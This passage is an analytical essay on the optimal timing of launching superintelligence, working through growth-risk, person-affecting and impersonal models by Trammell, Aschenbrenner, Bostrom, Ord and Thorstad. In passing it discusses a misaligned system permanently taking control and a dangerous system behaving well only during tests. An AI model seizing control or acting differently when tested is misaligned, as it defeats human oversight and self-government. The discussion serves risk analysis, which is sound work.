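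In the model, a planner can give up some consumption each year to lower the risk. The amount depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as consumption grows. The planner balances the value of a 1 percent increase in consumption, which is proportional to C^(1−γ) where C is consumption, against the yearly risk multiplied by the value of humanity's future. With γ at 1.5, a common estimate, doubling consumption reduces the value of a further 1 percent increase by about 29 percent. Because the value of the future eventually levels off, the planner keeps giving up consumption until the yearly risk has also fallen by about 29 percent.

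The yearly risk therefore rises while society is poor and falls once it is rich, a pattern economists call a *Kuznets curve*. Long-term survival is possible only if γ is above 1, because otherwise the planner never spends enough on safety. When γ is above 1, faster growth helps in a second way, because people who expect a richer future have more to lose and so take more care now.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by assuming 2 percent growth and using Stern's figure of 0.1 percent for today's yearly risk. In their example, the risk peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. By similar arithmetic, freezing all technology at today's level of risk for ten years would lower the chance by about 0.6 points. In the earlier example, ten years of safety work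 reduced the transition risk by almost 4 points, so a delay that produced such progress could easily be worth the extra risk.

According to *Summary*, a digest of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad criticized an earlier version of the model for treating consumption as the source of risk, when the most worrying dangers come from technology. The 2024 version meets this objection by letting technology raise the risk directly. But it still assumes that society can always become safer by holding consumption steady and spending the gains from new technology on protection. Nobody has shown that this is true of engineered pathogens or superintelligence. If it is false, society cannot escape these dangers by spending more on protection. Aschenbrenner himself conceded in an earlier draft that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if the danger grows fast enough as the economy expands.

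### When acceleration raises the total risk

Developing a technology faster has no advantage when the danger comes from developing it instead of living with it. If each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, doing the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the yearly risk as proportional to the pace of development raised to a power ζ. Doubling the pace multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the number of years, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). The total stays the same if ζ is 1 and doubles if ζ is 2, which might happen if simultaneous experiments overwhelmed the people checking them.

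Good policy can make acceleration safer even in that case, because some protections cover many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases costs the same no matter how many laboratories work with viruses. By contrast, each laboratory needs its own safety cabinets. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model exaggerates the benefit of shared protections.

Accelerating technology is also dangerous if safety measures don't improve faster along with it. Treaties, inspectors and public understanding may take years to develop however fast the technology moves. In one example, the danger grows with technology while safety measures improve only with time. The total risk stays finite with slower technology but grows without limit with faster technology. If the yearly risk starts at 10 percent, one version gives about a 16 percent chance of catastrophe in the first century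 with slower technology and 84 percent with faster technology.

One participant in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that rushing ahead makes no sense if the peak of risk is very high and risk has only begun to rise. In the simplest model this is wrong, because getting through a higher peak faster avoids even more risk. The objection holds if society can use the time before the peak to lower it. The same participant suggests spending a larger share of resources on safety without changing the rate of growth.

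The planner in the model also acts for everyone, but governments and companies compete. In another forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter argues that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Under the timing rule, a government that put its own risk of conquest at 1 percent a year might deploy a protective but dangerous AI system immediately, even though a background risk to humanity of 0.1 percent a year would justify waiting 33 years. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds, in a model of competing firms, that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

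AI might also take decisions away from people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an economy run by AI whose goals were fixed before anyone realised that growth was dangerous. Such a system would not spend more on safety as it grew richer, and faster growth would raise the risk of extinction.

In a later version of their work, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. Some readers have drawn broader conclusions from this. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's statement that this rate stays positive as long as existing technology poses any risk, then concludes that slowing progress usually makes catastrophe more likely. *AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest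 risk.

The safest speed of technological progress could be above zero but below today's. Suppose a dangerous period takes 100 years at a certain speed, with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, and new experiments add the same amount of risk at that speed. If ζ is 2, meaning that doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk from experiments, the chance of survival is about 82 percent at that speed and 78 percent at either half or double it. A society already moving at double speed should slow down, even though stopping would eventually be fatal because the background risk would continue.

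### Bringing protection forward

The argument supports faster progress in general only if most of the danger comes from existing technology, safety measures keep pace and a safer period lies ahead. The conditions for speeding up protective technologies are much weaker. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding or slowing all research. They also say their results are not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, because in their model growth reduces risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

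Suppose a tool for making deadly viruses will be invented in ten years, and a vaccine against those viruses in twenty. During the ten years between, the risk of extinction is 0.5 percent a year, or about 5 percent in total. Doubling the speed of all research halves the gap and reduces the total risk to about 2.5 percent. Delaying both inventions by ten years leaves it at about 5 percent. Developing the vaccine ten years sooner, or delaying only the tool by ten years, removes the risk.

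So background risk does not always favour speed over delay. Holding back the virus tool until the vaccine is ready makes people safer, but holding back the vaccine leaves them exposed for longer. The same AI system might be able to design both the virus and the vaccine. Delaying it would then delay the vaccine too, unless the regulator could give access to vaccine researchers but not to people who wanted to make the virus.

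## Weighing delay against extinction when only existing people count

The timing rule based on background risk counts only catastrophes. It leaves out ordinary deaths, about 62 million a year, which are harms of delay if superintelligence could have prevented them. Bostrom's models include these deaths but exclude future generations, so they show how far a person-affecting view supports developing superintelligence sooner.

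His comparison with heart surgery introduces most of the variables. The best time to operate depends on how strongly the patient dislikes risk, how much she prefers earlier years to later ones, how much better she would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 percent a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If launching has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises average remaining lifespan when

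(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. Charles Jones's economic models lead to a similar conclusion, since the risk worth taking is much higher if AI can reduce mortality.

One of Bostrom's tables is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", which makes the result easy to misread. The inequality shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent. It ignores how people value extra years and who receives them. Bostrom told a critic that it is not meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, and he writes in the paper that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

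### How long to wait

The choice looks different if launching later would be safer. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a yearly rate m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk that launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls as safety research advances, so that after t years it is p = p₀ × e^(−rt). If the risk falls by a share g each year, r = −ln(1 − g). Expected remaining life is then

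E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p)/m₁

The first term is the time people live before launch. The second is the chance of surviving until launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point at which further waiting stops being worthwhile:

m₁ + r × p = m₀ × (1 − p)

Suppose the risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting another year cuts it by 5 percentage points, which adds 5 percent of 1,400 years, or 70 years, to each person's life expectancy. People also live through the extra year. But 2.5 percent of them die during it, and each loses an even chance of 1,400 years, for an average loss of 17.5 years per person across the population, so waiting is clearly better. The gain and the loss become equal once the risk has fallen to about 19 percent.

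Solving the condition for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The optimal delay is (1/r) × ln(p₀/p*), or zero if the risk is already below p*. This rearranges the rule in Bostrom's appendix. The table applies it to several illustrative cases.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
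|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

The results follow the pattern in Bostrom's own table of waiting times. Most waits last less than ten years, and long ones require both a high initial risk and fairly slow progress. He also reports that a low risk justifies a delay of a couple of months if safety improves exceptionally fast. The rule gives about seven weeks for a 1 percent risk that falls by 99 percent a year.

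If safety never improves, the rule implies immediate launch even at a 95 percent risk, because waiting achieves nothing and 95 percent is below the 97 percent limit in the first inequality.

The rule sets a target level of risk, so the remaining wait shrinks as the risk falls towards that level. Someone who repeated the calculation every year would get the same remaining wait each time, and so never launch, only if the risk stayed the same.

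The assumed death rate is a more serious problem. At 2.5 percent a year, 200 million of the eight billion people now alive would die in the first year, more than three times the actual number. Bostrom derives this rate by treating a remaining life expectancy of 40 years as a constant annual risk of death, but most people now alive will die decades from now. The model therefore exaggerates the losses from a short delay.

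The condition uses the death rate around the time of launch. If 1 percent of people alive today were dying each year by then, the risk at which to launch would fall from 19 to 8 percent in the example. If the risk started at 50 percent, the wait would rise from about nine years to 17. The 97 percent result would not change, because it depends only on average lifespans.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

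Adding up 1,400 years of life counts a year in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also considers a pure time preference of 3 percent a year. At that rate, the long life is worth about 33 years and the ordinary one about 18, so the long life is less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable. The highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

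He then supposes that life after launch would be twice as good as it is now, because of better health and greater abundance. Finally, he allows for *diminishing value*, meaning that ten extra years matter less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Drawing on health economics, he raises discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, so doubling the years multiplies their value by only about 1.67.

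The table applies his equations to three cases. Each row adds an assumption to those above it.

| Assumption | Launching now beats never launching below | Wait: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Wait: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Wait: 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | 8 months | None |
| 3 percent discount rate | 44% | 11 years | 2.6 years | 29 years |
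| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years | None | None |
| Diminishing value | 61% | 8.4 years | 1 year | 4 years |

When safety improves quickly, these assumptions change the wait by only a few years, which supports Bostrom's claim that his conclusions are fairly robust. But when it improves slowly, the same 50 percent risk can justify either launching immediately or waiting 29 years, depending on whether people discount later years and how much better they expect life to become.

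Discounting can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. If life after launch is only longer, discounting makes people more patient, because it reduces the value of the distant years they hope to gain. If life also becomes much better, impatient people want the improvement sooner. With life twice as good, a 3 percent discount rate shortens the wait in the first case from 9.2 years to 6.7.

Immediate launch is not always best, even if the technology would improve quality of life without limit. With a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in the discounted model is still about 3.6 years. A larger improvement increases what people lose by dying before launch, but it also increases what they lose if the launch goes wrong.

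### Fast development, then a short pause

Research may improve safety much faster once people have the actual system to study. Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, researchers work on weaker systems and theory. In the second, a system capable of superintelligence exists, but its developers delay launching it. They can run it under controlled conditions, look for failures, and use its abilities to speed up safety work.

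He expects the easiest improvements to come first. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for a few weeks or months after the system becomes available, then at 25 percent for around a year, at 5 or 10 percent for several years, and at 2 percent from then on.

This explains why his pauses are short. With the 3 percent discount rate and a doubled quality of life, but without diminishing value, further waiting is worthwhile during the fastest period if the risk is above about 3 percent. The threshold rises to 12 percent when progress slows to 25 percent a year, and to 37 percent when it slows to 5 percent a year. If the fastest period lasts four months and the next lasts a year, a system that starts with a 20 percent risk should launch after about ten months, and one that starts with a 50 percent risk after about 16 months.

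The second system would still have a 25 percent chance of killing everyone. In the model, the pause ends because more waiting reduces the danger too slowly, so a short optimal pause does not mean the system is safe.

If decision makers can also control the first phase, Bostrom often finds that they should shorten it to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner. In one scenario, a capable system would arrive in five years by default, and one of his results puts the best launch time at 1.3 years. He summarizes his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that nobody fully controls the timing, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

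Using test results to decide when to deploy can work better than setting a fixed date. In Bostrom's version, the initial risk is equally likely to take any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, developers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average estimate has fallen from 50 percent to 40. Under his assumptions, a pass lowers it to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64.

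Testing lets developers launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures. Bostrom finds that it always helps on average, though it may shorten or lengthen the wait. But if a dangerous system behaved well only during tests, a pass would be much weaker evidence than he assumes in his model. He also points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans based on the results.

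The death rate might also change during the wait. Systems just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous by helping people build biological weapons or by provoking a war, which would favour a shorter pause. A breakthrough against ageing would favour a longer one. Bostrom suggests that if researchers expected to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch, because most people could expect to survive that long.

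### Priority to people who are worse off

An average hides disagreements about when to launch. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and people who are poor or miserable have less to lose if launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom therefore argues that *prioritarianism*, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off, favours an earlier launch than his other models do.

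Bostrom argues that poor countries are not an exception. Although their populations are younger, he says, their residents have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries because their life expectancy is lower. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, but the gap in average remaining years is much smaller.

The conclusion also depends on who counts as badly off. Someone might think that a person of eighty has already had a full life, unlike a child killed by a failed launch. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, and on it the best launch date would be significantly later. He thinks the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He sees no reason why people's seventy-first year should be worth less than their seventieth if medicine restored their health.

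He supports this with a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that many old people value their lives highly, but it fits less well with Bostrom's assumption that life after launch would be twice as good. Most of these patients seem to value a year in excellent health at most about 9 percent more than a year in their current health. For them, life after launch would be twice as good only if it brought much more than health.

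The prioritarian argument also assumes that badly off people would receive the treatments. If they had to wait decades while rich people were treated, they would share the risk of a failed launch but get much less of the benefit. An elderly patient who could not get treatment in time would gain nothing from an early launch.

### If nobody lives for 1,400 years

The most striking results come from assuming the long lifespan. Bostrom also considers a case where success adds only 20 years, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 to 60. The highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching then falls to 33 percent. Using the same 60 years in the timing model makes a larger difference. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from about nine years to more than 19.

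Critics have called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and some suggest that a much larger number would favour immediate launch in nearly every case. That is true of the choice between launching now and never launching, but not of the rule for when to launch. With no discounting, even an unlimited lifespan would shorten the nine-year wait by only about three months. The results therefore depend on radical life extension, but once people can live for centuries, extending their lives further hardly changes the results.

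They also depend on superintelligence being the only likely way to achieve it. If ordinary medicine, perhaps with help from weaker AI, could slow ageing within thirty years, many people could wait for a safer launch and still benefit. Bostrom accepts this and models a sharp fall in mortality, but he gives no probability for it in his paper. He has said in discussion that progress against ageing has been slow and that expensive treatments might reach few people. Those are reasons to doubt the possibility but not to ignore it, and including it in a model would lengthen the optimal delay.

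Other critics point to cryonics, which preserves people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, death during a pause might not be permanent. Bostrom thinks existing methods have at least a decent chance of being good enough, but doubts that many people would use them. For a public policy, low uptake seems a stronger objection than technical uncertainty, because a pause would still kill nearly everyone who chose not to be preserved.

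### A gamble without consent

A heart patient can refuse surgery, but nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom would not require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

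He doubts that they would get it. He expects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to the age of 1,000. This is a guess, and people's answers could depend on their age and health. But Bostrom's equations cannot show that it is wrong, because they are based on how long and how well people live, not on what risks people would choose to take.

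Bostrom says that people's stated preferences may not match their interests, for instance because they are mistaken about the danger. Haggstrom regards overriding their wishes on that ground as paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects a version that would accept a 95 percent chance of killing everyone for a chance to extend their lives.

A defender of early launch could answer that a pause also imposes a choice on people without their consent. A dying patient might want to take the gamble, and a pause removes her chance. Her complaint has some force, but unlike the patients in Flanigan's argument, she would also be risking the lives of people who do not want the treatment. Consent therefore makes a unilateral launch harder to justify than a unilateral pause, but it does not settle what a majority should choose.

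The problem is clearer if we replace the risk of extinction with guaranteed deaths. Suppose someone offered to kill 97 percent of humanity, chosen by lottery, to give 1,400 years of life to each of the remaining 3 percent. In the simplest model, the offer is equivalent to a 97 percent chance of extinction, but most people would find it horrifying.

Bostrom replied that actively killing people may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue. He added that the lottery would leave some people far better off than others, which egalitarians might reject even if everyone had an equal chance. The first reply could weaken his own argument, because if allowing deaths is less bad than causing them, deaths during a pause may also count for less than deaths from a launch, and his models weight the two equally.

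### People's wishes for their children and for humanity

Existing people care about more than their own lifespans. A grandmother who would benefit from an early launch might prefer to wait for the sake of her grandchildren. Bostrom thinks such wishes roughly cancel out, because young people might want an earlier launch for the sake of parents and grandparents who may not survive a long delay.

Bostrom's analysis counts only people who are already alive, and Haggstrom objects that it leaves out his concern for future generations. A person-affecting view can include that concern. If a life goes better when the things a person cares about succeed, many people now alive have a stake in humanity's survival, even if future generations don't count in themselves.

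In reply to critics, Bostrom has argued that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on preventing distant harms, and often leave debts to later generations. This is good evidence that people do not give future generations equal weight, but poor evidence that they would not mind if humanity ended with them.

Even a modest concern for humanity's survival could make the best launch date much later. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and people would give up 10 percent of their own expected lifespan to make humanity safer. Without discounting, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of nine, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19 percent to 6 percent. They could wait this much longer because delay beyond nine years shortens each person's expected lifespan only slightly at first.

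Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", the tactic of advancing a bold claim but retreating to a modest one under criticism. He fears that readers will take the paper as an argument for rushing ahead, while Bostrom can say that he was only working out the implications of one moral view.

In a note introducing the paper online, Bostrom says that other important factors would matter to the best date overall. He has said elsewhere that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a larger moral picture, though he thinks it useful to examine the parts separately. But his conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without limiting the claim to the person-affecting view. The analogy assumes that the patient will soon die anyway, which is true of each person alive today but not of humanity.

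### Survival without control

In the models, launching superintelligence either kills everyone or gives them long lives. But a superintelligence might instead keep people alive while permanently taking control. Bostrom notes that his risk figure covers only extinction, so the tolerable chance of a *misaligned* system, one whose goals conflict with people's, could be even higher, plausibly as high as 100 percent.

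This follows if only the length and comfort of people's lives matter. In the basic model, a comfortable world in which nobody could ever change how the AI ruled would count as a complete success. Someone who values self-government can give life in that world a lower quality weight, but the answer then depends heavily on that weight.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that launch goes wrong, which falls by a tenth each year. If it does go wrong, people still live for 1,400 years but permanently lose control. The best wait, without discounting, depends on how they would rate those years compared with the years after a successful launch:

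| Life after losing control | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Just as good | None |
| Half as good | 2.8 years |
| No better than being dead | 9.4 years |
| As bad as the successful outcome is good | 16 years |

Bostrom requires quality weights to be positive, so he excludes the last case. But some critics think this case may be likely, because a few people could control a superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else for centuries. Others reply that rulers with capable machines would have no economic reason to enslave anyone, though they could still do so out of cruelty or a desire for status.

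Longer lives would make a lasting tyranny worse. Death currently limits how long a tyranny can hurt any particular person, but a technology that let people live for 1,400 years could keep them alive under a regime they could neither change nor escape.

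## Weighing delay against extinction when all future people count

Suppose superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and this risk falls by 5 percent of its value each year. Developers should launch immediately under Bostrom's timing rule for people now alive, which ignores future generations. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later, and on that view the same risk can justify waiting decades or even centuries. Bostrom made the best-known argument for the impersonal view in 2003, which he began by describing delay as an immense and irreversible loss.

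### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10 trillion stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. With lifespans of about a century, each century of delay in settling those stars means about 10²³ fewer lives. A century has roughly 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay means more than ten trillion fewer lives.

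This is his most conservative estimate, because he assumes people will be biological. If computers could run human minds, he puts the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

By comparison, about two people now die every second from all causes. If possible lives count as much as actual ones, the deaths that critics of delay usually cite are a negligible part of the loss from delay. Bostrom assumes that the future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up, and that it matters little when people live. Someone who accepts all this might conclude that speeding up technology is the most urgent task.

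### Why Bostrom still puts safety first

Bostrom rejects that conclusion. He accepts that the loss from delay is permanent, since the energy of the stars is being "irreversibly degraded into entropy". But realistic delays would waste only a tiny share of that energy, whereas extinction would waste all of it.

If space settlement could last a billion years, starting a year late would lose a billionth of its value. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of that value, as much as ten million years of delay would lose. Galaxies last longer than a billion years, so Bostrom says a one-point reduction is worth a delay of over ten million years. He can therefore grant that delay is literally irreversible and still rank safety first, because his ranking depends only on how much value each outcome loses.

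His argument does not support every delay. The aim is to make eventual settlement as likely as possible, so a delay that exposes humanity to other dangers may do more harm than good. The earlier timing rule compared the yearly relative gain in the chance of a safe transition, p′/p, with the background risk, b. Bostrom's loss adds one term, so society should keep waiting as long as

p′/p > b + 1/T

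where T is the number of years for which settlement could last. If T is a billion, the new term is a millionth of a background risk of 0.1 percent. At that background risk, the best wait in the opening example is still a little over 30 years.

If there were no background risk, the best wait would be about 300 years, by which time the transition risk would have fallen to 1 in 50 million. At today's death rate, nearly 19 billion people would die in the meantime. Some readers will see this as a reason to be patient, and others as a reason to doubt the impersonal view.

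In 2003, Bostrom already gave a different answer for person-affecting views. If people now alive will almost certainly die before anyone settles the stars, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He thought this made extinction a very important concern, comparable to poverty and disease, but not an overriding one. If they have even a 1 percent chance of living long enough to benefit from settlement, they have an enormous stake both in avoiding extinction and in getting life-extending technology soon. They then have to balance safety against speed, as Bostrom does in his 2026 models.

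### Whether progress brings the end closer

Bostrom's calculation assumes that settlement ends when the stars run out. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord considers the possibility that people's own inventions end settlement sooner. He imagines all progress, including science, the economy and moral norms, moving forward by one year and staying a year ahead. If life keeps improving, people at almost every later date would be slightly better off.

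But humanity will not last forever. If its end has a fixed date, perhaps because the sun burns out, speeding up progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final quality. If faster progress also brings the end a year closer, perhaps because some invention destroys humanity soon after its discovery, people lose a year at today's quality and get nothing in return. Ord compares this second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

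Ord gives the algebra in his chapter on humanity's trajectory. If v₀ is the value of a year now, v₁ is the value of a year at the end, and all progress moves forward by d years, the total value of the future changes by about

(v₁ − v₀) × d if the end has a fixed date

−v₀ × d if progress brings the end forward equally

The path between now and the end does not affect the result, because humanity lives through it either way.

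Ord treats delay as the reverse of an advance, in which humanity spends longer at roughly today's level and then continues along its old path. The table applies this to an invented case where a year today is worth 1 and the final year is worth 10.

| Change to all progress | End has a fixed date | Progress brings the end forward |
|---|---|---|
| One year sooner | +9 | −1 |
| One year later | −9 | +1 |

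With these numbers, delay is better only if the chance that progress determines the end is above 90 percent. If the final year is worth 1,000 instead of 10, that chance must be above 99.9 percent. So even a small chance of a fixed end favours speed if life at the end will be much better than life today.

Counting a year's delay as a gain of one year ignores the dangers people face while they wait. Ord notes that an advance might let humanity skip some of the risk it would otherwise face in the coming period. By the same reasoning, a delay would add to that risk. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, a year's delay gains one year at today's quality but loses, in expectation, a thousandth of everything that follows. This is worthwhile only if the rest of the future is worth less than 1,000 years like this one. Someone who expects a vast future can therefore justify a delay only if it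 makes that future safer.

A permanent slowdown has larger effects. If the level of progress determines when humanity ends, and progress runs 1 percent slower forever, humanity spends about 1 percent longer at every stage, so the total value of its future rises by about 1 percent. If humanity ends at a fixed time, it never reaches the last stages it would otherwise have reached. However, Ord doubts that many changes in the pace of progress are permanent, because whatever speeds up progress would often have happened later anyway.

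### All progress or one technology

Ord's result concerns a change to all progress at once, which no regulator can bring about. Delaying the treatment by three years kills 300,000 people and has no effect on when humanity ends. Pausing one dangerous invention also differs from delaying all progress, because safety research and moral debate can continue during the pause.

Ord argues in his essay that if advancing all progress would do harm but advancing some kinds would do good, advancing the remaining kinds must be even more harmful. He suggests that it might be right to promote moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even to delay technological and economic progress. But he says he is not arguing that progress is bad, and his reasoning does not imply that stagnation would be better. He objects that historians can show how much progress has improved people's lives without showing whether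 it has also brought humanity's end closer.

Some defenders of progress accept this framework and still favour speed. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a newsletter post, argues that if humanity destroys itself, it will probably do so early, while still confined to Earth and badly governed, whereas if it survives until a fixed end, it will probably achieve much more. The post concludes that if the two futures are equally likely, people should act as if they were in the more valuable one. It adds that people should slow down if, for example, self-destruction is 15 times as likely and the other future is only 10 times as valuable.

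Ord's formulas, though, depend on the value of the final year compared with a year today, not on the total value of each future. At odds of 15 to 1, moving progress forward is worthwhile if the final year is worth more than 16 of today's years. The final year of a civilisation spread across many stars could easily be worth more than that, which strengthens the post's case for speed.

But the more valuable the future is, the more reason people have to protect it. Ord calculates that if humanity could last a million years, bringing all progress forward by a year would be roughly as good as raising its chance of surviving near-term dangers by one in a million. He thinks that improvement in the chance of survival is much easier to achieve.

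The post also suggests speeding up only technologies that reduce risk or leave it unchanged, but says these may be hard to identify. It gives the example of early nuclear physicists, who could have foreseen large explosives but learned only later that their work would lead to weapons able to destroy whole cities.

### Giving later people less weight

All these calculations give a life a million years from now the same weight as a life today. Bostrom says his conclusion holds with some discounting, but it does not hold with much. With a pure time preference of 1 percent a year, delaying settlement by a year reduces its present value by about 1 percent. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point then justifies about one year of delay instead of ten million. At a rate of 0.1 percent, it justifies about ten years.

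Pure time preference has the same effect on the timing rule as background risk. In the opening example, the first year of waiting raises the chance of a safe transition by about 0.56 percent, so anyone who discounts later lives by 1 percent a year should launch immediately. Ord objects that if progress brings humanity's end closer, a case for speed that depends on impatience amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

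Bostrom's argument also assumes that creating happy people is good. Someone who is neutral about this can say that leaving the stars unsettled is no loss to anybody, but must then say the same about the generations that extinction would prevent, apart from what those generations mean to people now alive. Neutrality therefore removes both the vast loss that Bostrom attributes to delay and his main reason for putting safety first.

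On some views, extinction would be a great loss but delay might not be. One such view, which Ord's framework can accommodate, values people's average wellbeing at each time, added up over the years. Settling more star systems then adds nothing unless people's lives get better, so a delay might waste very little, while extinction would still end what could have been billions of good years. Anyone who holds this view has less reason to hurry than Bostrom does, but almost as much reason to guard against extinction.

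Future lives might also be bad. If people permanently lost control to rulers who made their lives worse than not existing, human survival would have negative value on a view that adds up welfare. The present might be bad too. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* acknowledges in a note that, if animals count, technology may have done more harm than good because of factory farming. If that suffering makes the present total negative, the −1 and +1 in the table swap.

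### If the danger never goes away

Bostrom's figure of ten million years assumes that a humanity that avoids extinction now will probably last a very long time. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) questions this. In David Thorstad's simplest model, which he takes from Ord, each century that people survive has a value v, and each century has the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

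v × (1 − r)/r

If the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing the risk in later centuries. Their chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If they survive, they gain this century and everything expected after it, worth v/r in total. Multiplying the two gives f × v. The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk leaves more to prevent but also lowers the expected value of surviving. Removing this century's risk entirely is therefore worth one century, whether the risk was 20 percent or 0.1 percent.

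If this century's extinction risk is 20 percent, cutting it by one percentage point is worth about five years of human existence at today's level. The cut is worth more if later centuries are better than this one. This table, based on Thorstad's results, gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like this one.

| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
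|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | about 75 million |

The last row fits a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a constant speed. Thorstad urges caution about this scenario because demographers expect the human population to shrink, and because the expansion would have to begin soon to make much difference.

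Bostrom's conclusion can hold despite a high risk today if the risk soon becomes very low and stays there. Thorstad calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.01 percent afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries, even without growth. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only three.

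Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die before the year is over, so she should try to enjoy the time she has. If humanity is like the second person, it has little reason to give up a cure today for the sake of a distant future.

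Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly. Settlements on Mars would protect people against an asteroid, but probably not against an engineered virus or a hostile superintelligence. Greater unity among nations would help, but even if a country with 5 percent of the world's people came to care about everyone alive, it would care about only 20 times as many people. He leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period. This is a large omission in a dispute about delaying AI, because a safe superintelligence might be able to control the other dangers.

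In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects to calculations that treat a small increase in the chance of surviving for a billion years as a small achievement. If the danger recurs, even a 1 percent chance of lasting that long requires the risk of extinction to stay below about 1 in 2 million in every century. People today might make their own century safer, but they can do little about the risk thousands of centuries from now.

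Thorstad shows how this changes an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who calculated that a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes would cost $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. The cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 if the calculation includes a total extinction risk of 20 percent a century and counts only the reduction in this century's risk. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

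### How much uncertainty restores

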